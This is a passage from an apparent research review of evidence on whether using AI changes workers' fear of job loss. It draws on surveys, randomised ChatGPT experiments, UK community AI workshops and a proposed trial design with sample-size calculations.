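Gallup's panel allows researchers to compare each worker with their earlier self. Makridis reports that the weaker link among respected and cared-for workers remains in these comparisons, and also after adjusting for trends in each industry and occupation. Differences in personality are therefore unlikely to explain why management matters.

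Changes at work, such as an employer bringing in AI while planning layoffs, could still distort these comparisons. Staff may feel less respected at the same time, which would make poor management look like the cause of their fear. If a worker's fear and use of AI both rise in the same round, it is also unclear which rose first. A better test would be whether people who start using AI in one round become more afraid by the next, and whether people who become afraid in one round use it more by the next. Even this test would not separate the effect of using AI from the effect of working for an employer that has just introduced it.

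### Freelancers in Nairobi

The clearest contrary result comes from freelancers in Nairobi, a group with few protections. Those who used AI least were the most worried about losing work to it. For *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) surveyed 52 freelancers who found work through websites such as Upwork, and interviewed 20. They worked in writing, transcription, virtual assistance (remote administrative work) and software development.

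Differences in AI use accounted for only 6.3% of the variation in worry. If there were no link between the two, a result at least this strong would occur about 7% of the time, so the survey is too small to establish whether a link exists. Latif collected the answers in the first half of 2024, when AI tools were much weaker, and he suggests that unfamiliarity made people more uncertain about what AI could do.

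Using AI might reassure freelancers more than employees. A freelancer with plenty of clients can earn more by working faster, but if employees work faster, their employer may need fewer of them. In the interviews, Jasper, a web developer who had built up his own firm, wasn't very worried about AI. He said his team used to finish about three websites a month and could now finish three in a week. But his success could explain both his use of AI and his confidence. Iris, a virtual assistant with irregular work and bills to pay, was very concerned and expected most of her tasks to be automated.

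Some freelancers had also seen AI fall short or create new work. Theo, a software developer, said his workload dropped, especially in writing, until clients who had tried AI found problems with its quality and wanted people to edit the results. Marvin, a web developer, had noticed new jobs for Swahili speakers to help train AI systems, but he still expected AI to replace people like him eventually.

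Writers were the most afraid of the four groups, averaging 2.44 on a scale from 0 to 4, and transcribers the least, at 1.28. Yet writers were the least threatened group in Latif's model, which estimated AI's threat to each kind of work from the characteristics of its tasks. In the Hartley survey, using AI for writing was associated with less fear. Both contrasts would make sense if people are frightened by seeing AI do the part of their work that clients or employers pay them for, since freelance writers earn their living by writing and few American office workers do.

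### Does the link differ for disadvantaged workers?

No one seems to have published a direct test of whether using AI affects fear differently by income, education or race. Hartley and colleagues adjust for race and education but report a single link for all workers. Makridis comes closest. He says an employer's support matters most for workers with less seniority, fewer credentials and shorter track records, who have fewer other ways to reassure themselves, but Gallup's article gives no figures for this. He did find a difference by race in how engaged frequent users felt at work, but not in whether they feared for their jobs.

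The Hartley survey offers weak evidence that low-paid workers who use AI may be especially afraid. Cashiers who used AI put their risk at 34% and home health and personal care aides at 27%, compared with 17% for dentists and 11% for lawyers. These occupations appear only because their members were among the most likely to use AI for speaking or writing, and the figures for cashiers and aides come from at most 23 and 33 people respectively. The figures also don't cover cashiers and aides who did not use AI, so they cannot show whether using it affected how afraid they were.

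In the Ipsos survey, workers earning under $50,000 were twice as likely as high earners to expect to be replaced. Differences in AI use alone would make low-paid workers slightly less afraid than well-paid ones. If 20% of the lowest-paid workers and 50% of the best paid use AI, and users put their risk 7 points higher than non-users, the best-paid workers' average would be about 2 points higher (0.30 × 7). Something else, such as less secure jobs or more routine tasks, must outweigh the difference in use.

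By the same arithmetic, AI use would explain only a small part of the racial gap. If Black workers are 12 points more likely than white workers to use AI at work, that would raise their average perceived risk by less than one point. If low-paid workers used AI as much as the best paid do now, their average would rise by about 2 points, assuming that use causes the whole 7-point difference and affects them as it does everyone else.

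## What happens when people are randomly assigned to use AI?

In a 2023 experiment, Britons randomly assigned to use ChatGPT became no more afraid of losing their jobs to technology, and their opinion of AI improved. In a similar experiment that year, American professionals worried more about being replaced right after using it, but the effect was gone two weeks later. So a short session with a chatbot doesn't seem to make people more afraid for long, which weakens the idea that using AI explains why users are more afraid than non-users. But both experiments used early versions of ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have repeated them with a recent model or with enough disadvantaged people.

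### What a coin toss adds

In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, workers who used AI put their risk of losing their job to it 7 points higher than workers who did not. A gap like that has two parts:

$$E[F_1 \mid \text{user}] - E[F_0 \mid \text{non-user}] = E[F_1 - F_0 \mid \text{user}] + \big(E[F_0 \mid \text{user}] - E[F_0 \mid \text{non-user}]\big)$$

*F*₁ is how afraid a person would be after using AI, *F*₀ is how afraid the same person would be without using it, and *E* means the average. The first term on the right is the effect of use on the people who use AI. The bracketed term is the gap in fear between users and non-users that would exist even if nobody used AI, for instance because users do more of the work that AI can do. A survey measures only the sum of the two terms. If a coin toss decides who uses AI, the bracketed term is zero on average, so the sum differs from the effect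 of use only by chance.

Researchers can randomly assign only as much AI use as volunteers will tolerate, often less than an hour. Some people also ignore their instructions, so researchers usually compare the groups as assigned, which makes the measured effect smaller than the effect of using AI. If assignment raises the share of people using AI by 60 percentage points, and use makes 10% of those people afraid, the share who are afraid will differ by only 6 points between the groups.

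### Three tasks, with or without ChatGPT

The most direct test comes from the United Kingdom. Before collecting data for *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) registered predictions that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs, more negative about AI and keener on government support. The results supported only the prediction about government support.

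From 19 to 28 July 2023, the polling firm YouGov questioned 1,041 working-age adults for them. Chance put 504 in a group that the researchers encouraged to use ChatGPT and 537 in a group that they told not to. Everyone did the same three tasks:

1. improve a badly spelled, harshly worded email about a dispute at work;
2. judge how persuasive two texts of about 500 words were, one for and one against a universal basic income;
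3. answer three questions about a complex text, adapted from an American law school entrance test.

The survey took about 28 minutes. YouGov paid participants double its normal rate, and the top tenth of performers in each group earned a bonus. After the tasks, participants said how likely they thought they were to lose their job in the next five years, to technology or because of weak technological skills, and then gave their views on AI and social policy.

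| Statement | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Change in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, software or a robot will replace my job | 19% | 16% | −2.7 (−7.4 to +2.0) |
| I will lose my job because I am not good enough with technology, or to someone with better technological skills | 9% | 9% | +0.2 (−3.3 to +3.7) |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | 71% | +8.8 (+3.1 to +14.5) |
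| Products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | 56% | +7.5 (+1.4 to +13.6) |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | 58% | −8.3 (−14.2 to −2.4) |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | 39% | −10.2 (−16.3 to −4.1) |

The paper's text reports these changes as slightly smaller, at 5 to 8 points for seeing AI as beneficial and 7 to 10 points for seeing it as a threat or wanting limits. The table uses the paper's full results.

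The session's effect on the share of people who expected to lose their job to technology was not statistically significant. The top of the estimated range is 2 points, so the session is unlikely to have raised that share by more than that, and it may have lowered it. But the researchers counted only people who called a loss likely or very likely, so they would have missed anyone who moved from "very unlikely" to "unlikely."

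Why did people warm to AI without fearing for their jobs? Haslberger and his co-authors think they found ChatGPT useful and didn't go on to ask what such a useful tool might do to their own work. Most people who used it did rate it useful. Yet in an open question at the end, the ChatGPT group wrote slightly more about the limits of current AI and slightly less about coping with job losses. Perhaps they found ChatGPT useful and limited at once, which would be a good reason to feel safe. (The researchers first had to discard 38 answers that ChatGPT had probably written, 37 of them from the group allowed to use it.)

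Mood could also have played a part. People may have briefly felt warmly towards a chatbot that had just done a tedious task for them. The researchers asked their questions only once, immediately after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the better opinion of AI lasted.

### An average of zero

The fear of losing out to a more skilled person hardly changed overall, but it moved in opposite directions in different groups.

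| Group | People | Replaced by a more skilled person: without → with ChatGPT | Replaced by technology: without → with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 213 | 6% → 14% | 23% → 16% |
| Degree | 814 | 11% → 8% | 18% → 16% |
| Women | 335 | 13% → 7% | 20% → 15% |
| Men | 706 | 8% → 10% | 19% → 17% |
| Professionals and managers | 701 | 10% → 8% | 20% → 14% |
| Other occupations | 340 | 9% → 11% | 18% → 21% |

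People without a degree made up 21% of those whose education YouGov had recorded. Their fear of a more skilled person rose by 8.8 points, while the fear among graduates fell by 2.8. Averaged over the sample, that is

$$0.21 \times 8.8 + 0.79 \times (-2.8) \approx -0.4$$

or almost nothing, because there were four graduates for every non-graduate. In a workforce where 60% had no degree, the same two effects would produce an average rise of about 4 points. Weighting brought the researchers' own average to +0.2, but it could not turn a sample of graduates into a typical workforce.

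After using ChatGPT, non-graduates were less likely to expect a machine to take their job, though that fall could be chance, and more likely to expect to lose it because they lacked technological skills. If the rise is real, using AI may have shifted their fear from machines to more skilled workers. Jensen Huang describes this threat as losing your job to somebody who uses AI. It is not AI job displacement in the strict sense, because a person would still do the work, so a poll limited to replacement by AI would have counted these people as reassured.

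But the numbers are very small. Of the non-graduates, 109 worked without ChatGPT and 104 with it, so the rise from 6% to 14% means about 6 people were worried in the first group and 15 in the second. If two or three of those 15 had answered differently, chance could have explained the difference. The fall among women, from about 22 worried people to 12, is already within its margin of error of roughly 6 points. The data do narrowly support the claim that ChatGPT affected women and men differently.

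Haslberger and colleagues also split their sample by sex, education, age and type of occupation, and looked at ten outcomes for each. Chance alone should make about two of these 40 comparisons look significant at the usual 5% level, but they found six. Some of the differences are therefore probably real, but it is hard to tell which. The difference by education in fear of a more skilled person is one of the stronger ones, since chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred comparisons.

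The results are also inconsistent across groups. Fear of being replaced by technology fell by 7 points among non-graduates but rose by 3 among people outside professional and managerial work. Many people presumably belong to both groups, so at least one of those changes is likely due to chance.

The non-graduates in this sample were also probably more interested in technology than most. The researchers could not build ChatGPT into the survey, so they needed people who already had an account. When YouGov asked 34,211 people in the spring of 2023, fewer than one in six had one, and 82% had never used ChatGPT. Still, only 30% of the participants used ChatGPT weekly and 23% never used it, and the main results looked much the same without the frequent users. Two-thirds of the participants were men.

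YouGov supplied participants' household income, but the researchers did not report separate results for poorer people, and they reported none by ethnicity or disability.

### More support for training

Using ChatGPT also raised support for state-provided training by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, from an already high 4.13. Support for unemployment benefits and for a guaranteed job rose by 0.13 and 0.14 points, but either increase could be due to chance. Participants who used ChatGPT also placed themselves a third of a point further left on a scale from 0 to 10, though they answered that question just after endorsing several left-wing policies and may have wanted to seem consistent.

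Political scientists have usually explained such support as a kind of insurance that people want when they feel at risk. That can't be the whole explanation here, because support rose without any rise in average fear. Haslberger and his co-authors attribute the rise to sociotropic concern. On their account, people who had seen what ChatGPT could do felt safe themselves but thought others might not be, and wanted the state to help them.

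The experiment did not test this directly. Participants never said whether they expected others to lose their jobs, so the researchers inferred the concern from the policies participants supported. The results for individual groups also fit the insurance explanation better than the averages do.

| Group | Fear of a more skilled person (percentage points) | Unemployment benefits | Guaranteed job | Training |
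|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | +8.8 | +0.30 | +0.45 | +0.19 |
| Degree | −2.8 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.19 |
| Men | +2.4 | +0.28 | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Women | −6.0 | −0.29 | +0.08 | +0.02 |

The last three columns show changes on the five-point scale. Non-graduates became more afraid of losing out to a skilled person and more supportive of benefits and guaranteed jobs, while graduates changed little on either policy. Women became less afraid and less supportive of benefits, while men became more afraid and more supportive. Self-interest would produce this pattern. Training is the exception, because graduates came to support it as much as non-graduates did even though their fear fell slightly. This is the best evidence for the sociotropic account. Four small groups are too little evidence to settle the matter, but an average that looks like concern for others could combine people who felt more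 threatened with people who felt less threatened.

The published version of the paper, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), has the same 1,041 participants and main result, that using ChatGPT did not increase people's sense of risk. Its abstract is more cautious. It no longer describes the sample as near-representative or mentions a move to the left, and it emphasises support for "activating" policies, which help people into work. The abstract gives no figures by sex or education, so the group results above come from the 2024 working paper.

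The researchers don't expect the finding to hold for ever. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) says people may feel more at risk as AI improves, employers use it more, and it becomes clearer who wins and who loses.

### Writers of press releases and delicate emails

The experiment that did find a rise in worry took place six months earlier. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023), two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT and learned how to use it. The other half signed up for Overleaf,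 a document editor, so that both groups made the same effort.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how worried they were about AI replacing workers in their occupation, how optimistic they were that it would make those workers more productive, and how they felt about future advances in AI overall. Worry was 0.26 standard deviations higher in the ChatGPT group. If answers followed a bell curve, the average person in that group would be more worried than about 60% of the comparison group. The effect of actually using ChatGPT was probably larger, around 0.4 standard deviations, because a fifth of the ChatGPT group did not use it and some of the comparison group did.

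Excitement and overall optimism also rose. A poll with a single scale from concerned to excited would not have shown that some positive and some negative feelings grew at the same time.

The final version of Noy and Zhang's study, with 453 participants, includes follow-up surveys after two weeks and two months, which 92% and 83% of participants answered. By then the differences in worry, excitement and optimism had disappeared. Noy and Zhang interpret those differences as a short-lived reaction to a first encounter with ChatGPT. About two-thirds of the treated participants had never used it before, and 30% had never heard of it.

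The later surveys are good evidence that the shock of one session wears off, but the groups' use of ChatGPT had become too similar to test what happens to people who keep using AI. Two months later, 42% of the treated group and 27% of the comparison group had used ChatGPT at work in the past week. If regular use raised worry by 0.4 standard deviations, that 15-point difference in use would raise the treated group's average worry by only 0.06 standard deviations relative to the comparison group (0.15 × 0.4). With about 375 people left in the study, a difference below about 0.2 could easily go undetected.

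Several differences could explain why worry rose at first among the Americans but not the Britons. Noy and Zhang asked about workers in the participant's occupation, which falls between personal and societal fear, while the Britons answered about their own jobs. A marketer might well expect AI to replace some marketers and still feel safe. The ten-point scale also picked up small changes in worry. Most of the Americans were new to ChatGPT, whereas the Britons all had accounts.

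The kind of task may matter most. The Americans saw ChatGPT do work from their own jobs. It cut their average time by 40% and raised the quality of the result by 18%, and most of those who used it handed in its text with little or no editing. The Britons edited an email, weighed arguments about a basic income and solved a comprehension exercise, tasks that most people wouldn't consider their job. In the Hartley survey, too, fear was higher among people who used AI for tasks such as programming than among those who used it to write. An experiment could test this explanation by randomly giving some people tasks from their own job and others generic ones, but neither of these experiments did that.

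### When the algorithm is the boss

For low-paid workers, AI is often a system that manages them rather than a tool they use. In a field experiment that began in February 2023, researchers hired American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They told some workers, chosen at random, that an algorithm had decided who got which task, and told others that a member of staff had. They also randomly assigned workers either the task they wanted, which paid $3, or one that paid $1. In fact, everyone did the same work, rating short comments by experts.

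More than 1,500 people completed all three rounds of questions, the last of them several days after the work. When an algorithm assigned the tasks, workers were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort. But they were no more or less willing than other workers to let algorithms make public decisions, such as who receives food stamps or parole, even when the algorithm had turned them down for the better-paid task. Reading experts' comments about AI did change people's views on letting algorithms make such decisions.

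The experiment did not directly measure fear, because these workers did not use AI themselves and the researchers asked about public policy, not job loss. It does show that people can resent an experience with AI, and work less hard because of it, without changing their general opinions. An employer or pollster who looked only at opinions would have missed the algorithm's effect.

### Longer trials and newer models

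Half-hour experiments may miss fear that takes months to form. Some employers have randomised access to AI for longer, but mostly to learn about productivity. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes the largest trial covered here, in which Microsoft and 66 large firms randomised access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant from September 2023 to October 2024. The trial aimed to measure how six months of access changed the way office staff worked, not how secure they felt in their jobs.

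Butler, Haniyur and colleagues (2024) came closer to the question in *Dear Diary*, because they asked developers about their beliefs as well as their work. They combined a randomised trial of AI coding tools at a large software company with a three-week diary study. Regular use made developers find the tools more useful and enjoyable, but it didn't increase their trust in the code. This resembles the British result, in that people came to like AI without becoming convinced that it could work unsupervised. Butler and Haniyur worked at Microsoft, which sells such tools, and software developers have far more to fall back on than the most vulnerable groups.

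The best recent experiment with less-educated people took place in Argentina between September and November 2025. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45, of whom 520 had finished high school but had completed less than half of any further course. Participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop, and had to work out the cause from a short report and propose a solution. The experiment randomly assigned some of them an AI assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a much stronger model than the ones in the 2023 studies.

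The better-educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less-educated group without AI, but only 0.14 higher with it. Everyone then answered further questions without AI, and those who had used it earlier did no worse than those who had not. Less-educated participants kept a little of their gain, though they still scored lower than the better educated.

Such an experience could raise or lower fear. A shop assistant who finds that she can write a sound business report with AI may feel more employable. But she may also think that anyone with a chatbot could now write one, and a graduate who sees his advantage shrink has some reason to worry too. Cruces and colleagues measured task scores, completion time and how hard people found the work, but not fear of losing a job, so their results don't show which reaction is more common.

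The Argentine study could have checked the British result with one more question. It had about 260 less-educated people in each group, so the margin of error would have been 5 points, compared with 8 in the British sample, and a rise in fear from 6% to 14% would have been well outside it. But the Argentine sample still excluded some of the people who matter most here, because participants needed a personal computer. This made less-educated people somewhat harder to recruit and would rule out most residents of Ocean View.

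When the researchers ended the experiment by offering the assistant to participants who had worked without it, about 61% of the less educated and 63% of the better educated were interested in trying it. This counts against the common assumption that less-educated people avoid AI because they don't want it.

Haslberger has also designed a larger follow-up, with 3,000 people each in the United States and Germany. *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, Haslberger's outline of the study, describes showing participants videos, some of which simulate meeting AI as a coworker or competitor. Because nobody needs an account to watch a video, the sample can be larger and more representative. Researchers can also control whether the encounter is pleasant or threatening. But participants will watch AI rather than use it, so the study will not show whether the British findings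 hold for people who use today's models.

An experiment testing whether using AI makes disadvantaged people more afraid of losing work would have to recruit them deliberately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 14% in the share who are afraid, researchers would need to assign about 220 disadvantaged people to use AI and 220 to work without it. If the true rise were half as large, they would need about 720 in each group. Showing that the effect differs between disadvantaged and better-off people would take even more participants. None of these studies recruited that many people who are poor, disabled or from an ethnic minority.

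## What do workshops in deprived communities change?

After short workshops in two of the most deprived areas of the UK, residents felt they understood AI better and trusted its decisions a little more, though their trust stayed low. Nobody asked them about losing work, and there seem to be no published before-and-after figures on fear of job loss from any workshop in a deprived community. These workshops reach people the ChatGPT experiments left out, such as those without a computer or a ChatGPT account.

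### The Greater Manchester roadshows

Latham and Crockett (2024), in *Towards trustworthy AI*, describe their Community AI Roadshows, which began in July 2022. The two computer scientists, from Manchester Metropolitan University, worked with residents of Ordsall in Salford and Levenshulme in Manchester. People shared a meal, heard stories about AI in everyday life and debated real cases, voting on them with cards. They worked with pen and paper, so nobody needed a device.

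Twenty-nine people completed a questionnaire both before and after a session. The table gives their average scores out of ten.

| Measure | Before | After | Change as a share of the later score | Change as a share of the starting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of AI | 4.4 | 6.6 | 33% | 50% |
| Trust in AI decisions | 2.5 | 3.6 | 31% | 44% |
| Trust in AI decisions, one venue only | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3% | 3% |

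*Building Trust* (Crockett, Latham and colleagues, 2023) reports that understanding rose by 33%, which is the change divided by the later score (2.2 / 6.6). A percentage increase is normally measured from the starting score, which gives 50% (2.2 / 4.4).

The gain in understanding is probably too large to be due to chance, but the gain in trust is less certain. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin of error on the average for 29 people would be about 1.1 points, as large as the rise in trust.

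That rise also came mostly from one venue. If about half of the 29 participants attended the venue where trust barely moved, average trust among the rest must have risen from about 2.0 to 4.1. Trust rose most among older people, so the venues may differ only because one had an older audience. The difference could also come from a livelier debate. There were too few participants to tell which explanation is right.

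The study had no comparison group, so politeness towards the hosts may account for some of the gains. Most people also feel they understand a subject better straight after someone explains it. Some residents left early, and if ten people had left without learning anything, the average gain in understanding would have been 1.6 points instead of 2.2.

The roadshows provide even less evidence about fear of losing work. Residents heard about AI but did not use it, so the sessions did not test hands-on exposure. They almost certainly took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people had seen AI write a letter or a report. The questionnaire had no questions about jobs. Trust in AI is a poor proxy for this fear, because a bookkeeper who comes to trust AI's decisions may realise that her employer could trust them too. In the UK ChatGPT experiment, people's opinion of AI improved while their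 fear for their own jobs hardly changed.

### What the People's Panel adds

The roadshows also recruited residents for a longer commitment, the People's Panel for AI, which questions companies and researchers about their AI products. Twelve people signed up, and nine went on to join.

The panel members first had two days of training. On the first day they learned how an AI model finds patterns in data, how it can be biased and which laws apply. On the second they practised "consequence scanning", which means listing a product's intended and unintended effects, then deciding which to encourage and which to prevent. A panel session lasts two hours. A company pitches its product for 20 minutes and answers questions, then the panel confers for 25 minutes and gives its verdict. The pilot took six months and cost about £10,000, plus people's donated time.

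*Peoples Panel for Artificial Intelligence* (Latham and Crockett, 2023) includes interviews with seven panellists. The interviewers asked about data, confidence and awareness of AI, but three panellists brought up jobs. Patu Bhatt, a former accounts clerk, remembered hearing about a bakery that needed only seven people on its night shift, and said technology was good for productivity "but not for creating jobs". Jay Quincey, a photographer and volunteer, expected some people to lose their jobs and seemed resigned to it. Linda Davies, who makes jewellery, wondered who would pay people once the mundane jobs had gone, and said jobs give people a purpose.

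All three were talking about other people's work. Only one of the seven, a project manager at the Levenshulme community hub, clearly had a paid job at the time. Workshops in community centres may often attract people who are retired or out of work, and asking them about losing their own jobs would miss most of what they think.

Training had mixed effects on the panellists' trust in AI. Davies said the panel had given her "a basis for my suspicion". She had begun watching more programmes about AI, which worried her more, so the workshop seems to have increased her fear by leading her to more information. Two others had become warier of giving away their data. Bob Smith, who used to work in electronics, was surprised to learn that governments were looking into safeguards. Bhatt was happy to hear about useful applications but "a bit fearful" that they could go wrong, as computers did when the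 Post Office wrongly accused its branch managers of fraud.

These people were not typical of their neighbourhoods. One had a computer science degree, another taught digital skills and Smith had gone on from electronics to computers. But a panel gives residents a chance to change a product, which a single session can't. Quincey recalled hearing that HD Labs, a health technology company, had changed everything the panel suggested, and said this made him "feel massive". The company itself said it had acted on only one point and looked into others.

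Crockett and colleagues report that 57% of the businesses said the panel had influenced their ethical practices or product design. With so few sessions, that probably means four out of seven answers. Employees of two of the companies also co-wrote the paper. The panel comments only on products and has no say in how many staff an employer keeps after buying one, so even a successful panel might do little to reassure someone who fears for their job.

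### Later workshops and courses

Manchester City Council paid for a repeat in May and June 2024, with five one-hour roadshows in the north of the city. According to the Local Government Association's *Manchester City Council*, residents discussed students using AI for essays, automated decisions in social care, robot pets and self-driving wheelchairs. Kaleem (2024) reports in *Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI continues to inspire and grow* that 41 residents took part, about a quarter of them aged 65 or over, and that understanding of AI rose by 31% on average and trust in AI systems by 40%.

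Without the scores, it isn't clear what 40% means. If trust started at 2.5 out of ten, as it did in 2022, an ordinary 40% increase would take it to 3.5. If the researchers again divided the increase by the later score, trust would have risen to about 4.2. If they meant 40% of the whole scale, it would have reached 6.5, taking residents from distrust to moderate trust. Nothing indicates that the questionnaire covered job loss, though Kaleem highlights the comment "We need AI to assist us, not replace us."

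*PEAs in Pods*, the longer project by Crockett and others, worked with 21 people from three communities between 2022 and 2025. Linn's *Evaluation Summary* (2025) reports that everyone who answered the project's survey agreed they had become more aware of how AI is used. One person who had always thought of AI as bad now thought it "could help people find a job". The survey is weaker evidence than the roadshow scores because it depends on people judging afterwards how much they had changed. Community members were also less likely than the researchers to answer the project's surveys, and some interviews with elderly participants ended early because of tiredness or illness.

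Manchester Metropolitan University's *Programme 3* describes four workshops in early 2024 on using AI to match people with jobs, each with up to six participants who had been homeless. The researchers had expected them to worry most about biased data and stigma, but participants cared more about how a system could show employers what they were good at, and about psychological support while applying for jobs. They chose training for employers as the best solution. People who have been shut out of work may care more about whether AI helps them get a job than whether it will take one away. The workshops produced no before-and-after measure of either concern.

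Participants in two other programmes that published scores used AI themselves. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) reports on a two-day workshop with ChatGPT. Google's *AI Works* (2025) covers short courses in the UK for school staff, small businesses and members of the trade union Community. The union members had an average age of 53 and were less confident with AI than most.

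| Participants | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 young adults of colour | Trust in chatbots' information or advice (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 2.92 |
| The same 12 | ChatGPT literacy (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.19 |
| Union members (145 before, 122 after) | Used AI at least weekly | 17% | 61% after three months |
| Women over 55 in all three Google groups | Used AI at least weekly | 17% | 56% after three months |
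| School staff (506 before, 471 after) | Optimistic about technology's effect on society | 66% | 87% just after training |

The young adults' trust fell, while residents' trust at the roadshows rose. Using a chatbot may have shown the young adults mistakes that a talk would not. But they were also younger than the residents and were considering AI for mental health support, where mistakes matter a lot. The fall was five points in total across 12 people, so it could be chance.

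Google had no comparison group either, but its research partner, Public First, polled UK workers before and after the courses. The share using generative AI at work rose only from 28% to 34% in that time, so the training probably caused most of the much larger rise among union members. The change in optimism is harder to interpret because it was smaller among union members (9 points) and the question was about technology and society in general. Google also sells AI and set up the courses to increase its use.

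Some of the people Google trained said they had become less afraid. One union member who now felt confident said AI "used to frighten the life out of me". Someone from a small business had gone from "almost like, fear" to believing that AI would help with their work but not do it for them. But a participant who worked in marketing still expected AI to change the role completely and had joined for that reason. These comments suggest that a course can reassure some workers, but people who disliked the training were probably less likely to attend a discussion group three months later.

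The clearest before-and-after evidence on job fear comes from university students, not a deprived community. *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025) reports interviews with students before and after they worked with AI in class. Beforehand, they feared the unknown and assumed that AI would take jobs. Afterwards, they were less afraid, and one said that "understanding it has made me fear it less". Confidence in using AI also rose by 0.63 standard deviations. But two students had become more confident partly because they thought people would ultimately reject AI, a belief that learning what the tools can do would not by itself produce.

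Libraries and charities are starting to teach AI skills to people at risk of digital exclusion. The UK charity Good Things Foundation is helping to produce a guide for library staff that covers the benefits and risks of AI. It also commissioned the research in *Developing AI Literacy With People Who Have Low Or No Digital Skills*, which in 2024 tested ways to support these learners. No published figures seem to show how fear of job loss changed during a library course, or during job training for low-income, disabled, homeless or refugee participants.

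### A trial that would settle the matter

To find out whether using AI changes disadvantaged people's fear for their jobs, researchers would need a randomised experiment with working-age people in deprived areas who have rarely or never used AI. The sample should include both job seekers and people in work. The training programme described in Good Things Foundation's *Good Things secures £1.1 Million from Google.org to equip UK Workers* might be a suitable setting, since about 30 community organisations will teach basic AI skills to more than 11,000 people. Since Google's charitable arm is paying for the training, independent researchers should choose the questions and publish the results.

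Getting people to turn up to a trial would be difficult. *When no one shows up (at first)* (Munarini, 2025) describes an unpaid workshop on AI in hiring for which ten people had registered. One was there at the start. Three more arrived over the next forty minutes, two of whom had not registered. The Manchester projects paid people £15 an hour in vouchers, met in familiar places and provided food. A trial should do the same. It should also assign people to groups only after they have arrived and answered the first questionnaire, so that no-shows don't distort the comparison.

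Chance would then put each person in one of three groups:

1. The first would learn to use a current AI model on tasks from their own job, or the last one they had. They would keep access to it for a year, with a loaned device if necessary and small payments for using it every week.
2. The second would attend roadshow sessions of the same length, with the same meal, and hear about AI without using it.
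3. The third would take a course on another subject, such as online banking, and be offered the AI course a year later.

Comparing the first two groups would show what using AI adds to hearing about it, and comparing the second with the third would show the effect of the information alone.

The main question should be "What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that you will lose your job in the next two years because AI does the work instead?" Participants should also estimate their chance of losing the job for any reason, which would separate fear of AI from general job insecurity. They should also estimate their chance of losing it to someone better at using AI, and say how worried they are. People without a job could estimate the chance that AI will stop them finding the kind of work they want.

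Researchers should ask these questions before the course, immediately after it, at three months and at one year. The later rounds matter most because the worry ChatGPT caused among American professionals disappeared within two weeks, and a year gives people time to see what AI does at work.

The trial would have to be large. If using AI caused the whole 7-point gap in perceived risk between users and non-users in the Hartley survey, and the first group contained 60 percentage points more regular users than the second, the two groups' average answers would differ by 4.2 points (0.60 × 7). To have an 80% chance of detecting that, each group would need

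$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 28^2}{4.2^2} \approx 700$$

people, if their answers had a standard deviation of 28 points. People who learn together also influence one another. With 12 people in a class and a modest similarity between classmates' answers (a correlation of 0.05), the number rises by 55%, to about 1,080. If 30% dropped out within a year, researchers would have to start with about 1,550 in each group, or 4,650 in all. That is less than half the number that the Good Things programme plans to train.

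The weekly payments are meant to keep the difference in use large. Google's courses raised weekly use among union members by 44 points, and the trial would need almost twice as many people if its difference were only that size.

If a trial of the planned size found no difference, its margin of error of about 3 points would be small enough to rule out the idea that using AI explains the whole gap between users and non-users. To learn whether disadvantaged people react differently from others, researchers would also have to run the trial in better-off areas, with about twice as many people per group in both places to detect a difference of the same size.

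## How does the fear affect views of AI, policy and work?

Workers who think technology will probably eliminate their job are less engaged, more burnt out and more likely to be looking for another job, but no study has shown that the fear causes this. Fear doesn't seem to keep many people from using AI. Experiments suggest that it makes people want to slow or regulate technology. They also suggest, less consistently, that it makes people want higher benefits. Few researchers have reported these effects separately for people on low incomes, and there seem to be no published results for ethnic minorities or disabled people.

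### Use, trust and training

Workers who fear AI might avoid it or learn to use it to keep up. Early evidence from Denmark suggested few avoided it out of fear. Anders Humlum and a co-author invited 100,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including journalism and software development, to take a survey about ChatGPT, and about 18,000 responded. Humlum told Chicago Booth, his business school, that very few gave fear of becoming redundant or dependent on the tool as a reason for not using it. Employers' bans and a lack of training held back more people.

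That survey is now mainly of historical interest because AI could do much less then. It also covered a country with generous support for people who lose their jobs and left out occupations with little exposure to AI, where many low-paid people work.

People who expect AI to replace them at work don't necessarily have a low opinion of it. In June and July 2026, Jacobs surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them within ten years expected it to do less harm to their country's politics. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because people who are enthusiastic about AI expect it to do a great deal, including their own work. Many people who expected to be replaced also thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their industry, so they may not have seen replacement as a loss.

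Fear may put people off retraining more than it puts them off AI. Naked Capitalism's *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) describes an experiment in which workers who felt threatened by automation planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. These were only plans, but a union might protect the job they already have, while retraining takes time and may not lead to another.

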